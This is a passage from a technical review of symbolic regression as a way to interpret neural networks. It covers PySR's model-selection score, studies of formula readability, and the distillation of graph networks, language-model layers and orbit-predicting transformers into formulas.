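*(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) argues that this gives an objective ranking, and dismisses PySR's selection score as a made-up trade-off. But the length assigned to a formula, L(H), is also a choice. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) shows that the formula with the shortest total description is also the most probable one, provided that L(H) is minus the log of the formula's prior probability. Anyone who changes the length assigned to a sine therefore changes how plausible they consider sines before seeing the data.

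A black box's outputs contain no noise, so in distillation the analyst must also decide how large an error matters, for example by treating errors as Gaussian with standard deviation s. In the running example, adding 0.2x₃ to x₁(2 + 3x₂) increases the formula from seven nodes and five distinct symbols to eleven nodes and six symbols (all constants share one symbol). This lengthens the formula's description by 11 ln 6 − 7 ln 5 = 8.4 nats, and stating the 0.2 to the nearest 0.01 adds another 3.0. The extra term shortens the corrections by 0.0133/(2s²) nats per row, so it is worth including from 18 rows on if s = 0.1, but only from about 1,700 rows on if s = 1.

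With enough queries to the model, minimizing description length will favor including any term the model uses, however small. It is therefore less useful for keeping formulas short in distillation than in fitting measurements, where data are limited.

### The selection score

PySR makes most of the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy after the search. Its fixed penalty on complexity is zero by default. During the search, it instead penalizes formulas according to how common their complexity is, so that it explores formulas of all complexities. It then returns the whole Pareto front and selects one formula from it for later predictions.

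The selection relies on a score. If a formula has loss Lⱼ and complexity Cⱼ, and the next simpler formula on the front has Lⱼ₋₁ and Cⱼ₋₁, then

score = −ln(Lⱼ / Lⱼ₋₁) / (Cⱼ − Cⱼ₋₁).

A high score means that a few extra nodes divided the error by a large factor. For the running example, with the mean squared error as the loss:

| Formula | Nodes | Loss | Score | Score from plain differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
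| 0 | 1 | 2.347 | – | – |
| 2x₁ | 3 | 1.013 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| x₁(2 + x₂) | 5 | 0.458 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| x₁(2 + 3x₂) | 7 | 0.0133 | 1.77 | 0.22 |
| x₁(2 + 3x₂) + 0.2x₃ | 11 | 0.001 | 0.65 | 0.003 |

The last loss is an assumed nonzero value. The eleven-node formula is exact, so its loss should be zero and its score infinite, but a real network would never match a short formula perfectly.

The seven-node formula has the highest score, so selecting by score alone would drop x₃. By default, however, PySR selects the highest-scoring formula among those whose loss is within 1.5 times the lowest loss on the front, according to its *API Reference*. Here the limit is 0.0015, and only the eleven-node formula meets it, so x₃ stays. The analyst has to set the selection rule to "score" to get the seven-node formula. Tan and colleagues give the formula for the score without mentioning the limit, so a reader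 of their paper might expect PySR to select the seven-node formula by default.

The limit keeps small terms in the selected formula only if the best formula fits very closely. Suppose the black box has irregular behaviour that none of the formulas can describe, and this adds the same amount to every loss. Once that amount exceeds 0.027, or about 1% of the output's variance, the seven-node formula comes within the limit and PySR selects it. The amount can easily reach 1% in real models. In Crabbe and colleagues' ten test cases, even the highest average fidelity was 0.988.

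The last column of the table shows another PySR option, which divides the plain drop in loss by the number of added nodes. It is meant for losses that can be negative, where logarithms don't work. With this option, 2x₁ scores highest, although it has no interaction. A formula's score also depends on how it is written. If the search had found x₁(2 + 3x₂) only in its nine-node form, its score would have been 0.88 instead of 1.77.

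The selected formula can score only slightly higher than the runner-up, and a reader who sees only the selected formula wouldn't know this. Tan and colleagues print the front for part of a network trained on particles that repel each other by an inverse-square law. The loss falls from 0.0513 at complexity 14 to 0.0260 at 16 and 0.0128 at 18, and then barely changes. The formulas at 16 and 18 have scores of 0.34 and 0.35. The formula at 16 gives the horizontal and vertical distances equal weight, while the formula at 18 gives the vertical distance 0.59 times the weight of the horizontal one.

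Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, provide a real case of vanishing features. They ran PySR on a standard test function of four features,

√(x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²),

and it returned x₁x₂ every time. This has three nodes and an R² of 0.997, but omits two of the four features. Mayrhuber and colleagues call parsimony a double-edged sword here, because an expert would have found the missing structure meaningful.

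The best length also depends on what the formula is for. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, distilled a network that had learned how a levitating magnet moves. The formula that best matched the network's rates of change had a complexity of 30, but a formula with a complexity of 23 was more accurate when they simulated whole trajectories. So they selected formulas by trajectory error. They also rejected any that did not depend on the control input. An analyst who knows that a black box uses a certain feature can likewise reject formulas that omit it, whatever their score.

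### What people find readable

All of this assumes that a shorter formula is easier to understand, which papers often take for granted. *GENSR* (2026), for example, counts the symbols in an equation and describes equations with fewer symbols as more human-readable.

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption with an online survey. They generated 1,000 random formulas and gave each respondent eight multiple-choice questions. Four were about what a formula computes, such as the approximate value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) at x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The other four were about how a formula behaves, such as whether it stays bounded while one variable runs through an interval. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer. The team recruited respondents from their own institutes, a Reddit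 forum for casual mathematics and Twitter, and got 2,672 answers from 334 people.

They multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, grouped formulas with the same basic characteristics, and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers. That left 73 data points, to which they fitted a linear model of readability, in per cent:

79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5o − 3.4a − 4.5c

Here ℓ is the number of nodes, o the number of operations, a the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, and c the number of times one of these non-arithmetic operations is nested directly inside another. Length has little effect by itself. In the running example, x₁(2 + 3x₂) scores 76.2, and adding 0.2x₃ lowers the score only to 74.4. The four nested sines score 49, although they have the fewest nodes. If the model is right, banning nested functions makes formulas much easier to read, while dropping x₃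 barely helps.

The model had an R² of about 0.5 and an average error of 26%, so it is a rough guide and can't distinguish 76.2 from 74.4. The survey used random formulas with no subject matter, so a doctor reading an equation about age and tumour size may find quite different things hard. The survey also didn't ask which variables matter most or interact, though people usually want to learn this from a distilled formula.

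Virgolin and colleagues then used their model in an evolutionary search, in place of the node count, and ran both versions 50 times on each data set. Among the more accurate formulas on each front, the new version had significantly lower test error on nine of twelve data sets. On a data set about the heating needs of buildings, its typical formula had 13 nodes and an error of 0.085, compared with 8 nodes and 0.132 when the search minimised length. The longer formulas tended to contain fewer functions such as sines and exponentials. A strict limit on node count can therefore reduce accuracy without making formulas more readable, although the team judged the readability of these results themselves rather than asking new readers.

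People differ in which formulas they find interpretable, so a single measure of simplicity may not suit everyone. *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues, 2024) studies a system that learns each user's preferences. While the search runs, the user repeatedly sees two formulas and picks the more interpretable one. A small neural network learns from these choices, and the search uses its predictions as the measure of simplicity.

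Forty-two computer science and engineering students tried the personalised search on two data sets, with about ten minutes of searching for each. Each student then compared four pairs of formulas per data set without knowing where the formulas came from. One formula in each pair came from the student's own session, and the other, of similar accuracy, came from a search that used either the node count or the 2020 survey model. On average, the students preferred the formulas that were not personalised.

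A 2021 study of the same system found the opposite. Its participants gave about 100 answers per session, while the students gave barely 50. Simulations by Nadizar and colleagues suggest that the network typically ranks formulas poorly with so few answers. The 2021 version also described formulas to the network by only four characteristics, so the network needed fewer answers to learn. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the conflicting results. For now, an analyst with little time has no good reason to prefer a personalised measure to a fixed one.

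The choice of simplicity measure affects the formulas' accuracy. In simulations with three kinds of user, each with a different idea of simplicity, accuracy on test data differed significantly in seven of ten comparisons.

### Sparsity or mechanism

A reader may be able to calculate with a formula without knowing why it holds. Rowan and Doostan (2025) argue in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* that scientists need to know why, and that a sparse formula doesn't guarantee that they will. They reviewed 16 papers on discovering equations from data, all of which treated sparsity as interpretability, at least implicitly. Eight also took interpretability to mean that a reader can see how the formula behaves over a wide range of inputs, and only two took it to mean that the formula's terms have a known physical mechanism.

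Their first example is a beam fixed at one end, with a force F pushing on the other. Suppose that a search finds the displacement

u = λ₁F − λ₂F².

An engineer who knows how beams behave recognises the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as stiffening at large displacements. The engineer also knows that the formula must fail at high forces, since it predicts that beyond F = λ₁/(2λ₂), pushing harder bends the beam less. If F were instead hours of study and u a test score, the equation would be just as short, but nobody would have the prior knowledge to say what its terms stand for or whether the downturn is real.

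A model may not need to be sparse to be interpretable. Rowan and Doostan quote a formula for the energy stored in a stretched material, which contains a logarithm of a product of powers of exponentials. Nobody can tell how it behaves by reading it, but its meaning is clear because it has a known role in the theory of materials. They would say the same of a full neural network in that role. They also imagine a search that finds a short equation for how a substance spreads through a fluid. Three of its terms describe known processes, but the fourth, |∂c/∂x|c, has no known meaning even though it is short.

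They therefore define a model as interpretable if someone can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical part of a model derived that way. By this definition, Kepler's laws of planetary motion were not interpretable when he published them in 1619. They became interpretable about 70 years later, when Newton derived them from his mechanics.

The argument for parsimony is that leaving out small effects makes an equation more useful, as Tan and colleagues illustrate with F = ma. But they also say that the operators and variables should have physical effects that people understand. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both would be dissatisfied with a short formula whose variables have no meaning.

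Rowan and Doostan also give one of the best arguments for parsimony. A short equation that nobody understands yet is more likely to be derived someday than the equation inside a neural network. Newton could use Kepler's laws to check his theory because they were simple enough to derive from it. Rowan and Doostan also accept an awkward consequence of their definition of interpretability. A program that discovered a new basic principle would have produced an uninterpretable result, because basic principles can't be derived from anything more basic.

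The argument for parsimony has a weakness, because the length of an equation depends on which variables it is written in. Tan and colleagues note that symbolic regression assumes a simple equation exists in the measured variables, and that this assumption often fails. For example, the product x₁x₂ has three nodes, but if the data contain only the sum s = x₁ + x₂ and the difference d = x₁ − x₂, the same quantity becomes 0.25(s² − d²), which has nine nodes when each square is written as a product.

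How much this dispute matters for interpreting black-box models depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how a credit-scoring model uses income needs a formula that matches the model and that people can follow. There may be no underlying mechanism to find. If the score falls above a certain income in the formula, the analyst can query the model at those incomes to check that it does the same. Rowan and Doostan's objection applies when someone presents the formula as an explanation of the world, because fidelity to the model and brevity are not enough for that purpose.

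### Translating explanations back into formulas

Many users will never read the formula, only a description of it in words. Language models now write such descriptions easily, but they may round coefficients or leave out interactions. Mayrhuber and colleagues built a check for these changes. One language model explains the formula in words, and another turns the explanation back into an expression without seeing the original. A program then evaluates both expressions at 200 random inputs. The explanation passes if the largest difference is at most 2% of the target's standard deviation.

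If it fails, the first model tries again in more detail. The five levels of detail range from a single sentence about the overall trend to a full account of every term. The team tested the method on five data sets, with ten PySR formulas for each and five attempts per formula, using the small open model Llama 3 8B in both roles. Of the 250 attempts, 84% passed at some level. On the hardest data set, where the formulas had 12 to 17 nodes, 62% passed.

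Longer formulas tended to need more detailed explanations, but the correlation between node count and the level of detail required was only 0.28. On four of the five data sets, the required level varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between formulas. Node count is therefore a weak predictor of how hard a formula is to put into words, at least for this model.

The pass rate is a weaker measure of the quality of the explanations. Most of the successful attempts (63%) passed at the second level, where the instructions require only the terms and the direction of their effects. Nobody could recover coefficients that accurately from directions alone, so many explanations must have included the numbers, or even the formula itself. The second model also gets a hint about the size of its error when it retries. An explanation that a language model can convert into algebra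 doesn't necessarily help a person. Mayrhuber and colleagues plan a study with human readers but haven't done one yet.

Passing also doesn't mean the formula is accurate. On one data set, 90% of the attempts passed even though the formulas had an R² of only 0.12 to 0.30.

The test could be useful one step earlier, to compare the formula with the black box. In the running example, the threshold of 2% of the output's standard deviation is 0.03. Leaving out 0.2x₃ causes errors of up to 0.2, so x₁(2 + 3x₂) would fail despite its R² of 0.994. The largest error measures how much a small term can change a single prediction, which is hard to see in an average over all inputs.

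## Formulas for the internal parts of neural networks

For many networks, no formula short enough to read approximates the outputs well. The analyst can then try fitting formulas to parts of the network. A part usually has fewer inputs than the whole network and computes a simpler function, so a short formula is more likely to match it.

### Two small searches instead of one large one

The law of two nested functions that Cranmer and colleagues use as an example calculates a number z from 100 measurements of five features each:

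z = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₁₀₀)², where yⱼ = exp(xⱼ₃) + cos(2xⱼ₁)

An inner function turns each measurement into a number, and an outer function squares the sum of these numbers. If each function has N candidates, fitting them separately requires trying 2N candidates instead of N² pairs.

Splitting also reduces the number of features, which may matter even more. A search on the raw data has 500 features, while the search for the inner function has five and the search for the outer function has one. With addition and multiplication as the only operations, there are about 52,000 seven-node trees for five features and 2.5 trillion for 500.

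All this assumes that the network divides the computation as the analyst expects, which training doesn't guarantee. For example, suppose a two-part network computes the running example, f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + 0.2x₃. The first part could pass on h = x₁(2 + 3x₂) and leave the second to add 0.2x₃. But it could also pass on h³ if the second part takes the cube root. The network's outputs would be the same, but the formula for the first part would be longer and harder to recognise. If a hundred numbers pass between the parts, the network can also spread h across all of them, and perhaps none of them has a short formula. The analyst therefore has to make the network sparse before starting the search.

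### Messages that turn into forces

Cranmer and colleagues worked with graph networks, which treat particles as the nodes of a graph. A small neural network called the edge model takes the features of two particles and produces a list of numbers called the message. The graph network adds up the messages each particle receives. A second small network, the node model, predicts the particle's acceleration from this sum and the particle's own features.

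In Newtonian mechanics, the forces on a particle add up in the same way, but nothing in the training tells the network that its messages should be forces. A short argument shows when they must be. Let φ be the node model's function from summed messages to net force, ignoring mass. With one neighbour, φ(e₁) = F₁. If the network is accurate for any number of neighbours, then

φ(e₁ + e₂) = F₁ + F₂ = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂),

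so φ is linear. If the message has as many components as the force and φ is invertible, each message component is a weighted sum of the force's components. The addition step thus rules out disguises like h³. With 100 components φ has no inverse, because many different messages lead to the same force.

The team simulated four or eight particles in two or three dimensions, under laws that included springs, electric charges and attraction proportional to 1/r or 1/r². They compared four network designs, each trained to predict the particles' accelerations. The standard design had 100 message components, and the bottleneck design had two or three, matching the number of spatial dimensions. The L1 design had 100 components and a penalty on their average absolute value, which is LASSO's penalty applied to messages instead of weights. The KL design used a different penalty, which pushes uninformative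 components towards noise.

They then took the most active components and checked how well weighted sums of the true force components reproduced them. These are the R² values in two dimensions:

| Force law | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |

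On three of the laws, the L1 penalty did about as well as the bottleneck, and the analyst didn't have to choose the number of components. It failed completely on charges, but the failure didn't show up in the prediction error. The L1 network's error on two-dimensional charges was 52, against 50 for the bottleneck. In three dimensions, it predicted the charges better than any other design, even though its messages had an R² of 0.002.

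Symbolic regression on the messages followed the same pattern. Over the four laws in two and three dimensions, it recovered the correct form in all eight cases for the bottleneck, six for L1, four for KL and none for the standard design. One success, for springs with the L1 penalty, was

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the displacements between the particles and r is their distance. Apart from rounding, this is (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), which vanishes at r = 1, the springs' rest length. The coefficients 0.60 and 1.36 mix the horizontal and vertical forces, as the argument above allows.

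The number of successes depends partly on the program used for the search. Cranmer and colleagues give 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz as an example of failure for springs in three dimensions with the KL design, but their results table lists the same case as a success. They used Schmidt and Lipson's program Eureqa for the examples and PySR for the table.

A different architecture solved the problem involving charged particles. It computes an energy for each pair of particles, instead of a force vector, and sums these energies. Each message is therefore a single number and needs no penalty. The search found 0.0019q₁q₂/r, which has the correct form, plus terms that don't affect the motion.

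To test whether the network was necessary, the team also ran Eureqa directly on the features of six particles under a 1/r² force. The resulting formula fitted badly and contained none of the masses. This supports splitting the problem, but the comparison apparently changed two things, because the searches on messages were also given precomputed values of Δx, Δy and r.

### A new formula for dark matter

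The particle simulations had known answers. Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem without one, which was to predict how dense the universe is around a clump of dark matter, called a halo, from the properties of that halo and its neighbours. They used a simulation with 215,854 halos. Under the L1 penalty, only one of the 100 message components varied noticeably, so each neighbour contributes a single number. The formula for the excess density δ of halo i was

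δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇).

M is a halo's mass, r is the distance to a neighbour, and the Cs are constants. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that adds up the mass within 20 distance units.

Although the two formulas look different, the new one also, in effect, sums the mass within a fixed radius. Its fitted exponent C₇ is about 20, so once the power term dominates the denominator, doubling the distance cuts a neighbour's contribution more than a millionfold. Some of the new formula's advantage may come from fitting the radius to the data.

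In a further test, the team hid the densest fifth of the halos, trained a new network on the rest and found a formula of the same form. The average errors were:

| | Training range | Hidden, denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network within the training range and much more accurate outside it. This result shows how well the formula predicts the simulation, not how well it describes the network, because the team took only the formula's structure from the network and refitted the constants to the simulation. The formula fails as a description of the network outside the training range, where it predicts better than the network. On the hidden halos, the two sets of predictions must differ by at least 0.053 on average, because that is the gap between their errors.

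### SymTorch step by step

With SymTorch, Tan and colleagues apply this approach to any part of a PyTorch model that maps numbers to numbers:

1. Wrap the part and run the model on sample data, while the software records the part's inputs and outputs.
2. Run PySR on the recording, with a separate search for each output.
3. Choose a formula from each Pareto front, either by complexity or with PySR's selection score.
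4. Replace the part with the formulas. The original part no longer runs, which saves time and memory.
5. Fine-tune the rest of the network while the formulas stay fixed.

The last step is possible because the formulas are differentiable, so training can adjust the layers around them. After the replacement, the formulas exactly describe one part of the new model, but they still only approximate the part they replaced.

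Tan and colleagues repeated the particle experiments in two dimensions and added a pruning design. The network starts with 100 message components, and the software gradually switches off those that vary least over about 10,000 sample inputs, finishing 65% of the way through training. With pruning, the searches found the right form for all eight messages (two for each of four laws), as they did with the bottleneck. They found six with the L1 design and four each with the standard and KL designs. The paper presents pruning as having the advantage that the number of dimensions needn't be known in advance. However, it describes pruning as continuing until the number of components matches the system's number of dimensions, and gives no other rule for when to stop.

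"The right form" is also a generous standard. One of the pruned network's formulas for charges was

q₁q₂(Δx − 0.033)/((r + 0.036)r²) + 0.086,

which has a spurious constant next to one of the distances and no Δy. More interestingly, the formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² forces don't contain the mass of the particle that receives the message. As Tan and colleagues explain, the edge model can pass on accelerations instead of forces, and the node model then has no need to divide by that mass. Someone who read the message as a force law would wrongly conclude that the force depends on only one of the two masses.

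SymTorch can also replace a whole network with a formula, as in the damped-oscillator experiment. The same method recovered solutions of the heat and wave equations. For the heat equation, the search returned sin(3.144x)e^(−1.981t), which implies a diffusivity of 0.201, close to the true value of 0.200. The network's own adjustable parameter for diffusivity was 0.196 after training. For both equations, the formula fitted to the network's outputs gave a better estimate than the network's own parameter.

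### A chaotic system in ten measurements

Particles come with obvious variables, but many data sets don't. Tan and colleagues tested this situation with the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions:

ẋ = 10(y − x), ẏ = x(28 − z) − y, ż = xy − 2.7z

The network received only ten variables, each a mix of the original three with random weights. Its first layer compresses the ten linearly to three numbers, a small network in the middle predicts how fast these change, and a final linear step converts the three rates back to ten. SymTorch then replaced the small network with three formulas built from addition, subtraction and multiplication.

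The formulas don't look like the Lorenz equations. One of them is

x₀(−0.34x₁ − 4.46) − (x₁ + 0.53)(0.01x₂² − 16.31) + 8.72x₂.

Tan and colleagues give two reasons why the formulas differ from the Lorenz equations: the network's arbitrary choice of coordinates and its errors in modeling the dynamics. The choice of coordinates can't explain the term 0.01x₁x₂², because the Lorenz equations contain no products of more than two variables and a linear change of coordinates can't create any. That term must come from the network's errors or from the search.

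On the second half of the trajectory that supplied the training data, the network had a mean squared error of 8.2, compared with 15.7 for the formulas and 12.7 for the formulas after fine-tuning. The outputs' variance is about 8,600, so all three fit well. Averaged over 200 trajectories with new starting points, however, the formulas had much lower errors than the network, both before and after fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to its one trajectory. As in the dark matter example, the formulas were useful as a model of the system because they did not reproduce the network's behavior.

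### Replacing layers of a language model

The most ambitious experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers. Each layer contains an MLP, a block that takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536. That is far too many for symbolic regression, so Tan and colleagues first compressed the inputs and outputs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They kept 32 directions for the input and eight for the output, then searched for eight formulas per layer.

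They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the model's average negative log probability for the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The unmodified model scored 10.79. Two controls help to locate the loss. In one, the original block still runs, but between compressed inputs and outputs. In the other, the block is absent. The table gives the increase in perplexity:

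| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression only | Block deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

Tan and colleagues are right that compression causes most of the loss, since the first column is never well above the second. The appendix also tests each layer separately, and in 25 of the 28 layers, the increase in perplexity with formulas is within 10% of the increase from compression alone. The big exception is layer 1, where perplexity rises by 4.8 with compression alone and by 1,982 with formulas. Tan and colleagues replaced the least harmful layers first, so the experiment in the table did not include layer 1.

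These results don't show that the formulas capture what the blocks do. Deleting one block causes a loss of 0.57 and replacing it with formulas causes a loss of 0.44, so the formulas avoid only about a fifth of the loss. Even that reduction may not come from the formulas, because principal component analysis subtracts the average output before compressing and adds it back afterwards. Eight formulas that always returned zero would still supply the block's average output. A third control, with each block replaced by its average output, would show how much the formulas add, but the paper doesn't include one. It also gives no R² for the formulas.

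When more layers are altered, the formulas give lower perplexity than the compressed blocks they were fitted to. A perfect copy would give the same perplexity as compression alone, so the formulas can't be close copies at ten layers. Their errors evidently help, perhaps because simple functions give less extreme outputs for the unusual inputs that the other altered layers produce.

The efficiency gains are modest. Replacing seven layers makes the model 18.7% faster and saves 18.7% of its memory, though deleting the same blocks makes it 19.6% faster. Tan and colleagues write that the versions with one to seven replaced layers are on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among models of similar size, but in their table this doesn't hold for five or more. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has a perplexity of 14.21 and processes 6,048 tokens per second. The version with five replaced layers has the same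 perplexity but processes 5,302 tokens per second, and those with six and seven are slower than Llama and have higher perplexity.

The experiment has so far contributed little to interpretation. Each variable in these formulas is a weighted sum of 1,536 internal activations and has no known meaning, so even a short formula would not help a reader understand the network.

### Odd formulas for arithmetic

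The formulas for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at least have familiar variables, the numbers in the prompt. Besides addition, Tan and colleagues tested multiplication, temperature conversion and counting. For the product of two three-digit numbers, the selected formula was

x₀x₁ + x₁/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀).

The first term is the correct answer, and Tan and colleagues interpret the second as a systematic error, as they did for addition. But the sine of a whole number, in radians, varies almost at random from one number to the next. With the printed constants, the fraction is small for nearly every three-digit x₀ and very large at 132, 223, 842 and 933, where 31.3 sin x₀ is very close to 1.66. Nothing about multiplication makes these four numbers special. The most likely explanation is that the search used the sine to fit a few individual wrong answers.

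The formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is stranger still:

1/((x − 168.86)(x − 129.65)) + x/(x − 51.87) + 33.79

At 30 degrees the formula gives about 32, but the correct answer is 86. Since Tan and colleagues write that the model mostly gets this task right, either the paper misprints the formula or the formula doesn't describe the model. They report no measure of fit that would show which is true.

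The formula for counting the ones in a string of six binary digits ignores the last two digits and returns −4.8 for a string of zeros. Tan and colleagues suggest a link to proofs that transformers with limited precision can't count exactly in general, but those proofs concern strings of any length. Since there are only 64 strings of six digits, listing the model's answer to each would be more informative than any formula.

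These expressions show that the model's answers deviate from exact arithmetic when the prompt asks for the number alone. The search used only prompts and answers, with no data from inside the network, so it doesn't show how the model calculates. The expressions describe a 2024 model with about a billion parameters and can't be used to infer how larger or newer models do arithmetic.

### Orbits without Newton's law

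A strange formula can also be the main finding, as in the experiment with planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. To find out whether it had learned gravity, they trained it further to predict the strength of the force on a planet, then ran PySR on these predictions, with the true masses and distance as inputs. The formulas therefore describe the retrained model's force predictions, not its orbit predictions or any internal part.

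Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The searches on five samples of solar systems returned five other laws, among them

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and looked up the two most similar known cases. The search found Newton's law on all five samples, so PySR was able to find it.

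The control had an easier task than the transformer because it received each planet's mass directly. The transformer could barely infer the mass from positions, since a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, whose masses can be inferred from their orbits. The search still returned an incorrect formula, m₁/exp(r).

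The five formulas are good evidence that the transformer's force predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they don't show what the transformer does instead. The paper concludes that it behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. According to the appendix, the five samples are different sets of points from one test set, and the same retrained model, which is a single function, made all the predictions. If no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r describes that function, a search will return a poor fit that differs from sample to sample.

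Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure partly to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a separate list of numbers, random at first, so the transformer had to learn which bins were neighbours. In the trained model, the best weighted sum of these numbers recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86.

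Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain coordinates, with noise added for stability, and varied how many past positions each could use. They then looked for physical quantities inside the networks with linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of activations reproduces a given quantity. With 100 past positions, the probes recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² rose to 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. What the 100-position network encodes resembles Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, while the two-position network is closer to Newton's account, which is based on force.

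The result for two positions makes sense, because for a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² × (acceleration),

and a network that sees only two positions has to work out the last term. With a longer history it can fit the ellipse and continue the curve, which also predicted better. A search limited to masses and distance would have missed this solution, however long it ran.

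Still, a probe can only find quantities the experimenter thinks to test, and finding one doesn't prove that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues propose adding symbolic regression to search the activations without a preset list of quantities. Graph networks with suitable constraints have already come closer to this goal. In a 2023 experiment cited by Vafa and colleagues, Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into the network and recovered his law of gravitation from orbital data.

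### Classifiers and the direction of the gradient

Classifiers bring back the problem of the disguised h³. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether some quantity g(x) is above a threshold. The network can transform g in any way that preserves its order and still make the same decisions. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, writes such a network as

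F(x) = sigmoid(φ(g(x))),

where the sigmoid squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1 and φ is an unknown invertible function. A formula fitted to the probabilities has to reproduce φ as well as g, and φ may have no short formula even if g does.

Wetzel's solution is to fit gradients, the lists of partial derivatives with respect to each feature. Let f = φ(g) be the network without its sigmoid. By the chain rule,

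∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) ∇g(x),

so the gradients of f and g always point along the same line, and in the same direction if φ is increasing. Wetzel scales the network's gradients to length 1 and runs a genetic search for an expression whose scaled gradients match them. Removing the sigmoid first avoids numerical trouble, because a sigmoid is almost flat wherever the classifier is confident.

Suppose the network has learned g³ + g, where g is the running example. At the point (1, 1, 1), g is 5.2 and the network's value is 145.8. The gradient of g is (5, 3, 0.2). The network's gradient is 82 times as long, but both become (0.857, 0.514, 0.034) when scaled to unit length. The search can therefore find g without having to express the cube.

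Gradients can also distinguish formulas that agree on every record. For example, x₁(2 + 3x₁) and x₁(2 + 3x₂) give the same output when x₂ always equals x₁, but only the second has a slope along x₂. Wetzel argues that copying a network's output is different from interpreting the network, because the copy may rely on different features. Matching gradients is a stricter test than matching outputs, though in this example the network's slope along x₂ is an extrapolation, because x₂ never varies separately from x₁ in the data.

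The method needs access to the network's gradients, so it doesn't work on a strict black box. Its proof assumes smooth functions on a connected region, which categorical features violate. It also can't distinguish g from 5g or g³, so the size of a coefficient matters only relative to the others.

Whether the expression contains an interaction can even depend on which version the search returns. For positive features, x₁x₂ has the gradient (x₂, x₁), and log x₁ + log x₂ has the gradient (1/x₁, 1/x₂), which points in the same direction. Only the first expression contains an interaction, but both describe the classifier equally well. The analyst can recover φ by plotting the network's value before the sigmoid against g, the expression found. If g is right, the points lie on a single curve, which is the graph of φ.

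## Reading feature importance from an expression

An analyst with a formula for a black box usually wants to know first which features matter. There are several ways to find out, from checking which features appear in the formula to calculating each one's share of the variation in the output. These methods can rank the same features differently, so "x₁ matters more than x₂" means little without a definition of importance.

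### Presence and coefficients

A formula's output can't depend on a feature that doesn't appear in it, but a feature that does appear can still have almost no effect on the output, for example if it appears only inside a tanh that is always close to 1.

Absence from the formula says less about the black box, though fidelity sets a limit on what is missing. Let f be the black box and x₋ⱼ all the features except xⱼ. A formula without xⱼ can at best return the average of f given the other features, so

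1 − R² ≥ E[Var(f | x₋ⱼ)] / Var(f).

The right-hand side is the fraction of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every other feature is fixed. In the running example, f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + 0.2x₃, the seven-node formula x₁(2 + 3x₂) has a fidelity of 0.994, so the missing x₃ can account for at most 0.6% of the variance. A formula with a fidelity of 0.95 could be missing a feature that accounts for 5% of the variance.

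Coefficients are easy to interpret in a linear formula, where raising xⱼ by one unit raises the output by bⱼ. But they depend on the features' units. If x₃ were a length in metres, writing it in kilometres would change its coefficient from 0.2 to 200, making it the largest in the formula. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation removes this effect.

*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) calls the coefficient divided by its standard error a natural importance measure for linear models, but a less useful one when a feature appears in several terms. This applies to the running example, where x₁ appears in two terms and x₂ has no coefficient of its own.

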